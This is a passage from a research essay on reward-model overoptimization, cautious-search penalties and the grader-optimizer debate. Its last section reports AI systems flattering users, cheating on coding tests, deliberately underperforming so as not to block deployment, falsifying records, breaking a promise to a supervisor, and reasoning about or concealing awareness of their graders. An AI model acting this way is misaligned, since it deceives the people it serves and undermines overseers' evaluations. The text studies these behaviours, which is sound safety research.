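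This probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. Randomly flipped labels give reward models no consistent bias to learn, whereas annotators who all slightly prefer longer summaries push every model the same way. Optimization also moves answers away from the training data. Eisenstein and colleagues say that ensembles are known to estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad examples, but to underestimate it far from the training data, where all members may extrapolate alike.

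Later work has mostly made ensembles more varied or reduced the computation they need. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists some versions whose members share most of their network and others that average the members' weights into a single model. Neither change gives the members different training data, so a bias in the annotators' choices would remain.

### Why chi-squared punishes rare options more

A penalty on unfamiliar options doesn't rely on disagreement, so it can restrain a search even where all reward models make the same mistake. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue for replacing the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence,

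$$\chi^2(P \,\|\, Q) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\left[\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)} - 1\right].$$

Both measures depend on how many times likelier the search has made each option. KL averages the logarithm of that ratio, and chi-squared averages the ratio itself. If an option becomes a million times likelier, it is averaged in as 13.8 for KL and as about a million for chi-squared.

The effect on an exploit is easy to calculate. The policy that maximizes $\mathbb{E}_P[U] - \tfrac{\beta}{2}\chi^2(P\|Q)$ is

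$$P(x) = Q(x)\, \max\left(0, \frac{U(x) - c}{\beta}\right),$$

where the constant $c$ makes the probabilities sum to one. An option's weight now grows in a straight line with its score, where the tilted distribution's grows exponentially. Under the KL penalty, an exploit with a base probability of one in a million needed a lead of $13.8\beta$ points over ordinary options to be chosen half the time. Under this penalty it needs about $500{,}000\beta$.

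A limit on chi-squared divergence protects against disasters better than a KL limit but less well than a quantilizer. A 0.01-quantilizer has a chi-squared divergence of at most 99 and picks a one-in-a-million disaster at most 0.01% of the time. Other policies within the same chi-squared limit can pick it up to about 1% of the time, compared with 38% under the corresponding KL limit.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a guarantee from this. Let $r$ be the correlation between score and true value under the base distribution, $\sigma_U$ and $\sigma_V$ their standard deviations there, and $\Delta U$ and $\Delta V$ the average gains from optimization. Then

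$$\frac{\Delta V}{\sigma_V} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\Delta U}{\sigma_U} - \sqrt{(1 - r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

The part of the score unrelated to true value can contribute at most the square-root term. With normally distributed scores and $r = 0.9$, keeping the top 10% of options guarantees a true gain of at least 0.5 standard deviations, but if only the top 1% are kept, the bound drops to −1.9 and a gain is no longer guaranteed.

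The theorem doesn't require light tails or independent errors, so it is more useful than most of the results on random error. But $r$ has to be the true correlation. In the first section's example with 10,000 options, $r$ is only about 0.26 because the one disaster is so bad. Any sample that missed the disaster would show a perfect correlation.

### Penalties in simulated tasks

Laidlaw and colleagues tested these penalties on five tasks. In a traffic simulator, self-driving cars were rewarded for average speed, although the goal was short journeys. Without a penalty, they blocked the on-ramps so that the motorway ran freely. The reward for a pandemic policy ignored political drawbacks, and the reward for an insulin controller put too much weight on the price of insulin. A robot in a small grid could stand in a sprinkler that made all its tomatoes look watered. In the last task, a chatbot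 was trained to score well on a small reward model, while a larger one supplied the true reward.

The researchers also varied what the penalty measured. The usual penalty compares the actions the two policies would take in each situation. The other compares how often each policy ends up in each situation and takes each action there. The difference matters in the insulin task, where giving slightly less insulin at every step barely changes the actions but moves the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

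| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on situations and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | none |

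All figures are true reward, so higher is better. Optimizing without a penalty did worse than the base policy every time, and many times worse in traffic and insulin control. Both penalties prevented those collapses.

Including situations in the penalty mattered more than switching from KL to chi-squared. In the insulin task, a KL penalty on situations and actions reached −48.9, almost as good as chi-squared. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the two ways of measuring are equivalent, and chi-squared beat KL by only 0.13 points, while results with the KL penalty varied by 0.27 between random seeds. There is no figure for training the chatbot on the true reward because enough optimization could exploit the larger reward model too.

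### Pessimism when choosing among answers

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, apply the chi-squared penalty without training the language model. Their method draws many answers and randomly accepts or rejects each one, so that the accepted answers approximately follow the penalized distribution. They prove that past a certain point, extra draws do not make the result worse. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, best-of-n accuracy rose and then fell with more draws, while their method's accuracy rose and levelled off.

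They also prove a limit on what any such method can do. Let $\varepsilon$ be the reward model's root-mean-square error under the base distribution, and suppose we want to match a better policy $P^*$. Then there are cases in which every method falls short of $P^*$ by at least

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\,\varepsilon\sqrt{1 + \chi^2(P^* \,\|\, Q)},$$

provided that $1 + \chi^2$ is at least 16. If scores run from 0 to 1, $\varepsilon$ is 0.05 and the better policy draws only from the top 1% of answers, the shortfall is at least 0.125. Pessimism can keep extra search from doing harm, but it can't supply information that the reward model lacks.

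*From Curiosity to Caution* argues that this method is too conservative because it penalizes all unusual answers equally, whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about them. It instead trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical answers, then subtracts the network's prediction error from each new answer's score. A large error probably means the answer is atypical.

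The researchers trained the small network only on GSM8K problems but also tested it on two other sets of questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best number of draws and at 512 draws.

| Selection by | GSM8K (best / 512) | MATH-500 (best / 512) | BIG-Bench Hard (best / 512) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 / 71.5 | 11.5 / 8.5 | 17.3 / 1.7 |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6 / 81.1 | 12.3 / 10.1 | 18.5 / 11.0 |
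| Penalty alone | 81.3 / 80.3 | 13.6 / 11.9 | 22.9 / 22.1 |

The penalty nearly removed the decline on GSM8K. On BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of reasoning puzzles, accuracy still fell by 7.5 points. As the last row shows, choosing the most typical-looking answer worked better on both unfamiliar sets than using the reward model in any form. This is good evidence that typical answers are more often right, but it also means that the reward model offered little benefit for cautious optimization to preserve in those two cases.

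Khalaf and colleagues tune the strength of the search directly. Their method, HedgeTune, looks for the setting at which true value peaks, and it clearly outperformed ordinary best-of-n in their experiments. HedgeTune needs some measure of true value, so it suits tasks where people can check a sample of answers.

### Repairing the value model

All these methods work around the value model's errors, whereas adversarial training is meant to remove them. Engineers search for bad answers that the value model scores highly, label them as bad, and retrain the model. Collecting new human comparisons of the optimized system's answers works in much the same way, except that the system's own training finds the high-scoring bad answers.

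*From Curiosity to Caution* doubts that this can be complete, because examples of good answers are fairly easy to collect but nobody can list every way of exploiting a reward model. New searches still found errors in LeNet and KataGo after the retraining described earlier, which supports this doubt. A fair test of a repaired reward model therefore needs a new search against it, with an evaluator that took no part in the repair.

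Retraining can also be cautious without any new labels. Conservative objective models, a 2021 method from Brandon Trabucco and colleagues, fit a predictor $U$ to measured designs while pushing down its scores for whatever gradient ascent finds. The training loss is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[(U(x) - y)^2\big] + \alpha\big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{search}}[U(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}[U(x)]\big),$$

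where $y$ is the measured value and $\alpha$ sets the degree of caution. Since nobody measures the designs that the search finds, the method marks down real improvements along with exploits.

### Designs that somebody can measure

Trabucco and colleagues had problems like protein and materials design in mind, which test the whole argument unusually well. A learned predictor scores candidate molecules, a search maximizes the score, and a laboratory can then make the highest-scoring molecule and measure it. Researchers therefore don't need a gold reward model to stand in for the truth, and the difference between the predicted and measured values is the error that the search selected.

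Conditioning by adaptive sampling, which David Brookes and colleagues proposed in 2019, uses a generative prior for such problems. Like the plug-and-play networks, it multiplies a design's probability under the prior by a predictor's estimate $P(S \mid x)$ that the design has the desired property $S$. The method approaches this target distribution in steps, refitting the generative model to its most promising samples. Because $P(S \mid x)$ can't exceed 1, the target distribution makes no design more than $1/P(S)$ times as likely as it was under the prior. This is the quantilizer's bound with the predicted success rate $P(S)$ in place of $q$, so it gives less protection for more ambitious goals, where predicted success is rarer.

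Only some benchmarks in this field use real measurements. There are just 65,536 DNA sequences of eight letters, so experimenters can measure how strongly a protein binds to each one, and any sequence a search selects can be checked against its measured value. For longer proteins, computer benchmarks often use a second learned predictor in place of measurements, which has the same weakness as a gold reward model. Laboratory tests cover only the properties researchers thought to test, so a protein can glow as brightly as predicted and still be toxic.

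### How much gain caution gave up

In the language-model trials, caution did little harm to performance compared with uncautious search. On GSM8K, the penalized reward model's best accuracy was 3.3 points higher than the plain one's. But comparison with a flawed reward model is a weak test. The simulated tasks allow a stricter one because Laidlaw and colleagues also trained policies on the true reward.

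The chi-squared penalty on situations and actions achieved about 84% of the attainable improvement over the base policy in traffic, 86% in insulin control and 11% in the pandemic task. The usual KL penalty on actions achieved 70% in traffic and essentially none in the other two. These percentages may be too high, because they treat the result of training on the true reward as the most that is attainable. In the tomato task, the chi-squared penalty did better than training on the true reward, so that training evidently fell short of the best possible policy.

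The results are also probably better than a designer would get in practice, because the researchers tried a range of strengths for each penalty and reported the one with the highest true reward. A designer without access to the true reward couldn't do this. The researchers' theorem suggests a strength based on the correlation $r$, but a designer would have to estimate $r$ from ordinary behaviour.

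The pandemic case matters most for ambitious uses of AI. Even the best of the six penalties captured only 21% of the attainable gain there, probably because good pandemic policies look very different from the base policy, so the penalties excluded them along with the exploits.

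## The objection that agents need not search against their own values

In the experiments so far, researchers built the search to find high scores. Alex Turner, who also worked on the impact penalties described earlier, denies that an intelligent agent has to search for whatever its own values rate highest. In essays from 2022, he argues that the usual account of imperfect values and strong optimization describes one bad design, and that other agents could have flawed values without searching for the flaws.

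### Grader-optimizers

Turner attacks a design with two parts, an actor that proposes plans and a grader that rates them. Suppose designers want an AI to make diamonds. They build a grader that predicts how many diamonds a plan will produce, and train the actor to want plans with high ratings. Turner calls the result a grader-optimizer, an agent whose main or only goal is to increase the grader's output. If training works as intended, the agent cares about ratings, and about diamonds only as a way to get them. It would prefer a plan that tricks the grader into giving an enormous rating over any plan that gets its rating by producing diamonds.

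Whether an agent is a grader-optimizer depends on what it wants after training, so designers can use a grader during training without producing a grader-optimizer. The agent doesn't have to tamper with anything, because the grader can be hypothetical, such as Albert Einstein rating a plan after thinking about it. Ordinary planning doesn't make someone a grader-optimizer. A person who thinks of five ways to spend the day with their brother and picks the one that sounds most fun would be a grader-optimizer only if their sole goal in life were to find the plan they would rate as most fun.

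Turner is about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an equally capable actor, and about 90% confident even if the grader is somewhat smarter than the actor. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, he calls robust grading both extremely hard and unnecessary. One of his reasons is that the problem looks just as bad for simple goals, like moving a single strawberry, as for human values. If the complexity of human values were the obstacle, simple goals should be easier, so he blames the actor-grader design.

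This reasoning applies only to agents with many possible actions. Turner's list of simple goals includes playing tic-tac-toe, and a few lines of code can grade every position in that game perfectly. The grader becomes exploitable once the agent can also plan actions outside the game. Turner expects the problem to be fairly mild when the agent has few actions available, and he concedes that nobody can fool a grader that accepts only one plan, written out in advance. His claim is about agents that are supposed to find good plans their designers couldn't have specified.

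### The two children

In Turner's main thought experiment, a mother wants her son to take school seriously and can choose between two changes to his mind. The first would make him "value-child", who cares about working hard and behaving well, and the second would make him "evaluation-child", who cares about choosing plans that his mother would evaluate as hard work and good behaviour.

At first both do their schoolwork. But evaluation-child gets better at modelling his mother, who has a crush on his gym teacher and would unknowingly rate a plan slightly higher if it kept her son near the gym, so he starts spending more time there. Much later, he discovers that if he writes certain strange symbols on a blackboard with his head tilted at 63 degrees, his model of her returns a rating of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. Value-child could make the same discovery, but it would be no use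 to him, because writing the symbols isn't hard work.

Charles Foster, who defended Turner's argument in the discussion that followed, separates two steps in rating a plan: predicting its outcome and scoring that outcome. Let $M(p)$ be the predicted outcome of plan $p$, $O(p)$ the outcome that would really follow, $U$ the score for outcomes and $V$ their true value to the designers. The total error is then

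$$U(M(p)) - V(O(p)) = \big[U(M(p)) - U(O(p))\big] + \big[U(O(p)) - V(O(p))\big].$$

The first bracket is a prediction error, and the second is a value error. Evaluation-child wants $U(M(p))$ to be high, so both kinds of error can help him. Value-child wants $U(O(p))$ to be high, so a plan that only looks as if it will lead to hard work is a mistake by his own standards, and he has a reason to avoid it. But he has no such reason to correct any difference between his idea of hard work and his mother's.

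Value-child can still choose a terrible plan by accident. The commenter tailcalled imagines him reading about neurosurgery and asking a friend to operate on his brain to make him more hardworking, and the operation kills him. Turner agrees that this could happen. He claims only that value-child doesn't go looking for such mistakes, which should make them rarer but no less harmful.

### Values as influences on decisions

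Turner's second claim is that values are influences on decisions, which he calls shards. Training or experience builds them up, and each is active in certain situations. Someone who values candy might have thousands of small rules, such as reaching for candy when they see it or planning to get some when hungry. If one rule disappeared, or another took effect at a slightly different level of hunger, the person would still value candy.

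On this view, "maximize my candy value" makes no literal sense, because the rules don't add up to a number that the person tries to raise. An outsider could search for whatever stimulates the rules most strongly, but would probably find something bizarre that contained no candy. This wouldn't show that the person's love of candy was fake, because the person uses these values to plan and doesn't plan how to stimulate them.

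Turner concludes that values don't have to be right in every situation. A student who cares a little more about grades and one who cares a little more about learning will probably both do well at school. A man who is kind everywhere except in one holiday home, where he becomes abusive, can avoid it if he knows this about himself. Turner still expects a superintelligent agent that cares about paperclips and not about people to kill everyone.

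In the candy example, a person who lost one candy rule would still pursue candy, which shows that a value can survive small random damage. This isn't special to Turner's design. Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, points out that a grader that averaged a billion patterns would also work much as before if it lost a few. But people worry about systematic errors. If all of the person's rules responded to candy wrappers, for example, the person would not pursue candy.

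### Choosing how to search

Turner's third claim is that an agent able to think about its own thinking would avoid searches that it expects to mislead it. Foster illustrates this with an agent that rates every possible plan and picks the one it rates highest. The agent considers the effects of carrying out each plan, but never the effects of its method for choosing plans. If it considered the method, it would predict that searching every possible plan would lead it to one that exploits errors in its ratings, and it would search differently.

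The first section's example with 10,000 options shows what this could achieve. Suppose the agent would regard the disaster as bad, and knows that one of the 10,000 options is a disaster that it will mistake for the best. It can't tell which one, but it can work out that it should look at only about nine options, which gives an average value of 0.81. Evaluation-child would look at as many options as possible, because the overrated option is the one it wants.

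The result depends on how well the agent knows its own weaknesses. If it thought such traps were 100 times rarer than they are, it would look at about 99 options, and the average value would fall to roughly zero. Arbital raised the same problem with Smith and Winkler's remedy for the optimizer's curse.

An agent also needs a standard by which its own top-rated plan could be a mistake. Vivek Hebbar, a commenter, suggests that the agent might be loyal to an ideal set of values and treat its current ratings as an approximation of them. Wei Dai, another participant, replies that he doesn't know what his own ideal values are, so it's unclear what he would be approximating. Turner doesn't appeal to ideal values. He says the agent can predict that imagining a superintelligence designed to manipulate it would lead to fewer diamonds. That works for the first bracket in the formula above, but it gives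 the agent no way to discover that it has the wrong concept of a diamond.

Turner sketched such an agent in code that he calls preliminary. It starts with an empty plan, considers five changes, and keeps the first one that raises the predicted diamond value. It repeats this until it finds no improvement. This is still a search for a higher score, and many small improvements can add up to a very unusual plan. The agent is safer than one that rates every plan only if it mostly proposes sensible changes or detects when further search has become dangerous.

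### Direct search and learned policies

Turner's two children differ in what they want. Agents can also differ in when their optimization happens, a distinction that Beren Millidge describes as direct versus amortized optimization. A direct optimizer searches afresh for each decision:

$$\hat{x} = \arg\max_x U(x).$$

An amortized optimizer does most of its optimization during training, when it learns a policy $\pi_\theta$ whose weights $\theta$ are then fixed. After that, it maps a situation $s$ directly to an action $\pi_\theta(s)$. A chess player who plays the move that feels right is similarly relying on earlier practice, whereas calculating ten moves ahead is direct optimization.

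Most current systems, including KataGo, combine a learned policy with direct search. A language model that writes one answer uses its learned policy, and best-of-n adds a direct search. A coding agent that keeps revising a program until it passes the tests is searching directly for a passing result, though each attempt comes from a learned policy.

Either child could use either method. Evaluation-child might flatter his mother out of habit, and value-child might compare hundreds of ways to study. But the method affects which errors matter. With more time, a direct optimizer can find more of the errors in $U$. A learned policy mostly has the habits that training gave it, and running it again on the same problem isn't in itself a wider search for high scores.

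But training is also a search. Gao and colleagues' language models produced worse answers after reinforcement learning against a flawed reward model. The models need not have wanted high scores or planned how to get them, because the training algorithm strengthened whatever the reward model favoured. An AI can therefore learn to exploit a grader without being a grader-optimizer. Turner deliberately leaves out the search done by training, because his argument concerns how a trained agent thinks.

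### Wrong values in place of a fooled grader

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, gave the most detailed reply. He argues that any AI that accomplishes difficult things must carry out plans that have been very strongly selected. If a grader selects the plans, the agent may fool it, and if the agent's own values select them, those values may be wrong. Comparing the designs requires considering both dangers, and Shah thinks Turner considered only the first.

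His example is "almost-value-child", who values challenges that require hard work, so he keeps enrolling in harder courses and getting worse grades. Training an agent to value diamonds could produce similar mistakes. If the trainers mistake a picture of diamonds for real ones and reward the agent, it may learn to value pictures. If they reward thoughts about pretty, transparent rocks, the agent may later fill the universe with quartz.

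Turner answers that an agent doesn't need perfect values, and that Shah is applying arguments about graders to a different kind of mind. He asks Shah to imagine a person with a value that takes over completely when they see a particular QR code and is otherwise inactive. This value would probably change little about the person's life. Shah replies that he never claimed all imperfect values lead to disaster. His examples are values aimed at the wrong thing, which then guide all of the agent's planning. He adds that a grader doesn't have to be perfect either, only good enough that the agent can't exploit its remaining errors.

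Shah's argument is stronger. Turner's examples remove or weaken an influence, or add one that is rarely active, whereas the agent that values quartz pursues the wrong thing all the time. Neither shows whether training usually produces such values. When Wei Dai asked how the mother could make her son care about hard work, Turner suggested rewarding him with sweets and praise while he works, explaining why, and showing him appealing films about people who work hard. For diamonds, he proposes fine-tuning a pretrained model by rewarding it when it collects them. He concedes that open questions remain.

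Foster defends the design on the grounds that fewer things have to go right. Designers of a grader-optimizer need a grader that the agent can't exploit, and they also need to make the agent care about that grader's output. Designers of an agent that values diamonds only have to make it care about diamonds. Shah thinks both designs face versions of the same problem, which is judging accurately what the AI is doing. Trainers have to do this to avoid rewarding the wrong thing, and if they can do it, they already have a good grader.

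Instilling a value does require less judging than building a grader. A grader has to withstand any plan that a grader-optimizer can think of, whereas trainers who want to instil a value have to judge only the situations that come up in training. Turner emphasizes this difference, which is a real advantage. But after training, safety depends on how the value extends to situations the trainers never saw, which is also what Grace and Yudkowsky disagree about. Shah adds that an agent with instilled values may not stay safe as it gets smarter. He expects that if people could edit their own brains, several would destroy themselves through carelessness.

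By the end of their discussion, Foster still found agents with directly instilled values more promising on balance, though not obviously. Shah remained undecided, but leaned towards a grader for cases where people don't yet know what they want, because the grader can give its highest rating to plans that help them find out.

### The agent's own idea of a mistake

Byrnes makes the related objection that whether a plan is deceptive depends on who judges it. Suppose he wants diamonds and builds an AI that directly values diamonds, but its concept of a diamond differs slightly from his. If the AI finds something that fits its concept but not his, he will think it has exploited a loophole, while the AI will think it has found a clever new way to make diamonds. Its efforts to avoid fooling itself don't help, because the result really is a diamond by its own standards.

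Turner answers that different preferences don't make an agent an adversary. If he likes latte and his child likes mocha, the child isn't searching for drinks that he would overrate. He is right about motive, but Goodhart's Curse, as Arbital presents it, doesn't depend on motive. Turner would reply that his agent has no single $U$ to push to an extreme, so his defence depends on that claim about values more than on the agent's good intentions. He accepts that an AI that valued paperclips would keep choosing plans that are bad for people, but attributes this to its need for power and resources rather than to the optimizer's curse.

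Shah gives a case in which the boundary is unclear even to the agent. An AI with a huge number of diamond factories finds a process that saves energy but adds impurities. A saving of 0.001% is enormous at that scale, so the AI has a strong incentive to examine exactly how impure a diamond can be. Foster expects the AI to notice that repeated small concessions could leave it making things that it doesn't now consider diamonds, and thinks it might commit itself to a fixed limit, such as 99.9% purity. This seems a plausible way to prevent gradual drift, but it would also preserve any error in the AI's concept of a diamond when it sets the limit.

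### Agents that consider many plans

Wei Dai doubts that the two designs still differ when the search is wide. The more plans he considers, the more likely he is to find an unusually good one, but also to find one that fools him. People already invent destructive ideologies and join cults, although they consider few plans compared with a powerful computer. An AI as capable as a whole society might need to search as much as that society does. He also worries that an AI that avoids wide searches might lose in competition with one that doesn't.

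Turner replies that rating every plan is a poor way to compete, because the agent would have to spend effort protecting its judgement from manipulative plans that its own search keeps producing. He says that he usually considers at most three plans, and that most of the work lies in thinking of good ones. Shah answers that something must then have selected those three plans, and that their quality depends on how it did so. Turner suspects that deliberate manipulation by other people caused most of the human failures, though the discussion made him think that dangerous ideas are more common than he had assumed. He also accepts that one part of a mind can mislead another. For example, a desire for luxury might present a golden laptop as a way to help people by stimulating the economy.

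In a later comment, Byrnes distinguished having a grader from being a grader-optimizer, and Turner accepted the distinction. People generally do what feels like a good idea, so in a sense everyone has a grader. Only a hedonist, who goes further and tries to bring about the good feeling itself, is a grader-optimizer.

The distinction explains why an agent with a grader needn't try to fool it, but it doesn't remove the statistical problem. Two agents that each choose the top plan from the same 10,000, using the same ratings, will choose the same plan whatever their motives. Motive matters only when it changes which plans an agent thinks of, how long it searches, or whether it trusts a surprisingly high rating. Limited and cautious optimization are meant to control the same things, so Turner's reflective agent is best understood as one that limits its own optimization.

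### Telling the two kinds of agent apart

Turner denies one assumption in the original case for catastrophe, that an agent decides by searching for whatever scores highest. If the argument is right, a search is also less likely to reach the worst errors. The argument does not affect the premises that learned values contain errors, that some errors favour bad outcomes, and that a powerful agent acting on them could do great harm.

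The two kinds of agent should behave differently in some situations. Turner predicts that only a grader-optimizer would strongly want to be handed the plan with the highest possible rating. A reflective agent might be curious about that plan but would be wary of carrying it out. In Foster's example, an agent learns to collect a coin that is always at the right-hand end of a video game level. Researchers can't tell from its success there whether it is pursuing the coin or the end of the level, but they can find out by moving the coin. They could similarly give an agent a task where the result that satisfies the evaluator is no longer the one the task calls for.

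Good behaviour in such a test is ambiguous unless the agent believes it could fool the evaluator without being caught, because evaluation-child also does his homework while his mother is watching closely. Bad behaviour is ambiguous too, because an agent that doesn't care about ratings in general may still repeat a trick that training rewarded. An unfamiliar evaluator makes a better test. An agent that only has a habit should keep using the old trick after it stops working, whereas a grader-optimizer should study the new evaluator and look for a new trick.

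## What trained AI systems have done with flawed evaluators

An AI can learn behavior that its evaluator overrates without trying to get a high score. The best-known example is probably a version of ChatGPT that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 because it flattered users.

### The flattering version of GPT-4o

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short statement from the following week. In a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admits that besides flattering users, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company changed the model's standing instructions two days after the rollout and started restoring the old version a day later.

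OpenAI trains such models by reinforcement learning on a weighted mix of reward signals. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

A made-up example shows how a change in weights can do this. Suppose an honest answer scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.5 on the feedback signal, while a flattering one scores 0.8 and 0.9. If the feedback signal has weight $w$, the totals are $1.0 + 0.5w$ and $0.8 + 0.9w$. Training favours the honest answer when $w$ is 0.4 and the flattering one when $w$ is 0.6, even though each answer's scores on the two signals are the same.

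OpenAI's own tests of behaviour mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. But OpenAI judges such trials partly by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it had just started using as a reward in training, so a flattering model was likely to do well. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. None of OpenAI's pre-launch tests measured flattery, and the company released the update because users had responded well.

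This case is among the closest from these two years to the original worry, because the faulty signal came from people's reactions and the damage fell on people. But OpenAI describes changes in what it rewarded, not in how hard it optimized, so the case shows a worse value model leading to worse behaviour rather than a tolerable one failing under a stronger search. The gold-model experiments are better evidence for that second kind of failure. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the model was thinking about ratings.

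*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for MIRI, recounts OpenAI's explanation of why several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. OpenAI had built a reward model to give ChatGPT a "Nerdy" personality, and it happened to score answers higher when they mentioned such creatures. Training made these mentions more common, and OpenAI then fine-tuned other models on some of the resulting text, which spread the small, harmless quirk to them.

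### Cheating on written tests

Most of the other reported cases come from agents that write software, where the evaluator is usually a set of tests. METR, an organization that evaluates what AI systems can do, reported in June 2025 that recent frontier models were reward hacking. Rogero reproduces a table from that report, in which METR varied the wording of the instructions:

| Change to the instructions | Reward hacking |
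|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Asked to stick to approaches the designer would have had in mind | 95% |
| Asked not to cheat | 80% |
| Asked not to reward hack | 70% |
| Told that the work would help Alzheimer's research, and asked to take no shortcuts | 70% |

The order of the rows may mean little. If METR ran each version 20 times, for instance, 80% and 95% would differ by three runs. But none of the requests came close to stopping the behaviour, so a simple misunderstanding of the task is unlikely to be the main cause.

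A year later the cheating was bad enough to spoil a measurement. METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. METR counted it as cheating when the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy that the task ruled out. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts:

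| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. Counting the detected cheats as successes gives a time horizon more than 20 times longer than counting them as failures. The lower figure may understate the model's ability, since the model might have solved some of those tasks without cheating.

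GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model that METR had tested with the same software, though METR says the wording of prompts and tasks affects such rates. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says it didn't change its conclusions as a result, but warns readers against treating the evaluation as formal oversight.

It isn't clear that more capable models cheat more often. According to Rogero, a study by the coding company Cursor found that they generally do, except for OpenAI's GPT models. Another benchmark found the same pattern with Anthropic's Claude models as the exception, and a third found less cheating among more capable models. Task difficulty may be part of the reason these results conflict, since some models that behave well on standard tasks start to cheat on harder versions.

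These cases are weaker evidence about learned values than their number suggests. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between reward models trained on human preferences, AI judges, and written checks such as unit tests. An agent may need only ordinary programming skill to find something that a written check leaves out. Finding an option that a learned model of human values badly overrates could be much harder or much easier, and we can't tell which from cases of cheating on unit tests.

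The survey calls reward hacking an inevitable result of reducing rich human objectives to a simple score and then optimizing it. Wahi, who builds on the survey, disagrees and seems right. A single number can lose much information and still rank the options for a particular task correctly, in which case optimizing it does no harm.

### Reasoning about the grader

Reasoning models sometimes mention the grader in the text they write while working through a problem. These mentions are better evidence than cheating that a model is aiming for a high score, since cheating alone doesn't show this.

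In a March 2026 post, OpenAI measured how often its o3 model reasoned about rewards, grading or oversight that were not part of the scenario it had been given, which OpenAI calls metagaming. The study covered part of o3's training that aimed only at capabilities, before any safety training. In alignment tests, the share of samples in which the model remarked that this might be an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. In capability tests, such remarks stayed at zero, but metagaming overall rose in both kinds of test.

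In a test where the model could falsify records to avoid a penalty, reasoning about oversight became more common while the total length of its reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning does not explain the increase.

Later training, including safety training, had very uneven effects. The table compares the end of the capabilities phase with the released model on three tests:

| Test | Metagaming | Misaligned actions |
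|---|---|---|
| Falsely claiming to have finished an impossible coding task | 62.1% → 58.3% | not given |
| Deliberately underperforming because a high score would block deployment | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |
| Falsifying records | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |

OpenAI can't yet tell whether the apparent success in the last row means that the model now behaves well for good reasons or that it has only stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight.

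These tests also differ from most ordinary use. When OpenAI checked samples of real traffic, it confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of internal coding conversations and about 0.03% of ChatGPT turns. The two samples came from different models, so the rates aren't comparable. Successful reward hacking stayed very rare throughout the part of training that OpenAI studied, so a model can evidently reason a lot about its grader without often exploiting it. OpenAI doesn't regard metagaming as harmful in itself.

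A model's written reasoning can also leave out its awareness of a grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity showed signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned one. In Claude Fable 5, Anthropic suppressed the internal representation of the grader. The model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell, which suggests that the representation was helping it to score well.

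### Changing what a model believes the grader wants

None of this settles what a model would do if its grader rewarded something other than what its developers wanted. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI created this conflict by changing what the model believed.

The researchers fine-tuned two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. They didn't state the grader's preference in the prompt because a capable model might recognize a test and do whatever it thought the testers wanted. In one set of documents, OpenAI's grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty. In the other set, the preferences are swapped. The documents describe what each party wants but never how AI models respond, so the model has no behaviour to copy.

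The researchers had to state both parties' preferences because models infer missing information. In early trials, they trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership and then told it only what EU law supposedly favored. The model concluded that the leadership must agree with EU law. Stating that the two directly conflict makes that inference much harder.

Let $R_1$ be how often the model does something when it believes that the grader wants it and the other party doesn't, and $R_2$ how often it does the same thing when it believes the reverse. The researchers measure the difference in log-odds,

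$$\Delta = \log\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \log\frac{R_2}{1-R_2},$$

which is positive if the model sides with the grader. (A plain difference in percentages would understate the effect for behaviour that is already very common or very rare.)

In their main test of honesty, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, and then has to break the promise to finish its coding task. They compared an early and a late version of o3 from the same capabilities training:

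| Version | Broke promise, grader rewards completion | Broke promise, grader rewards honesty | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

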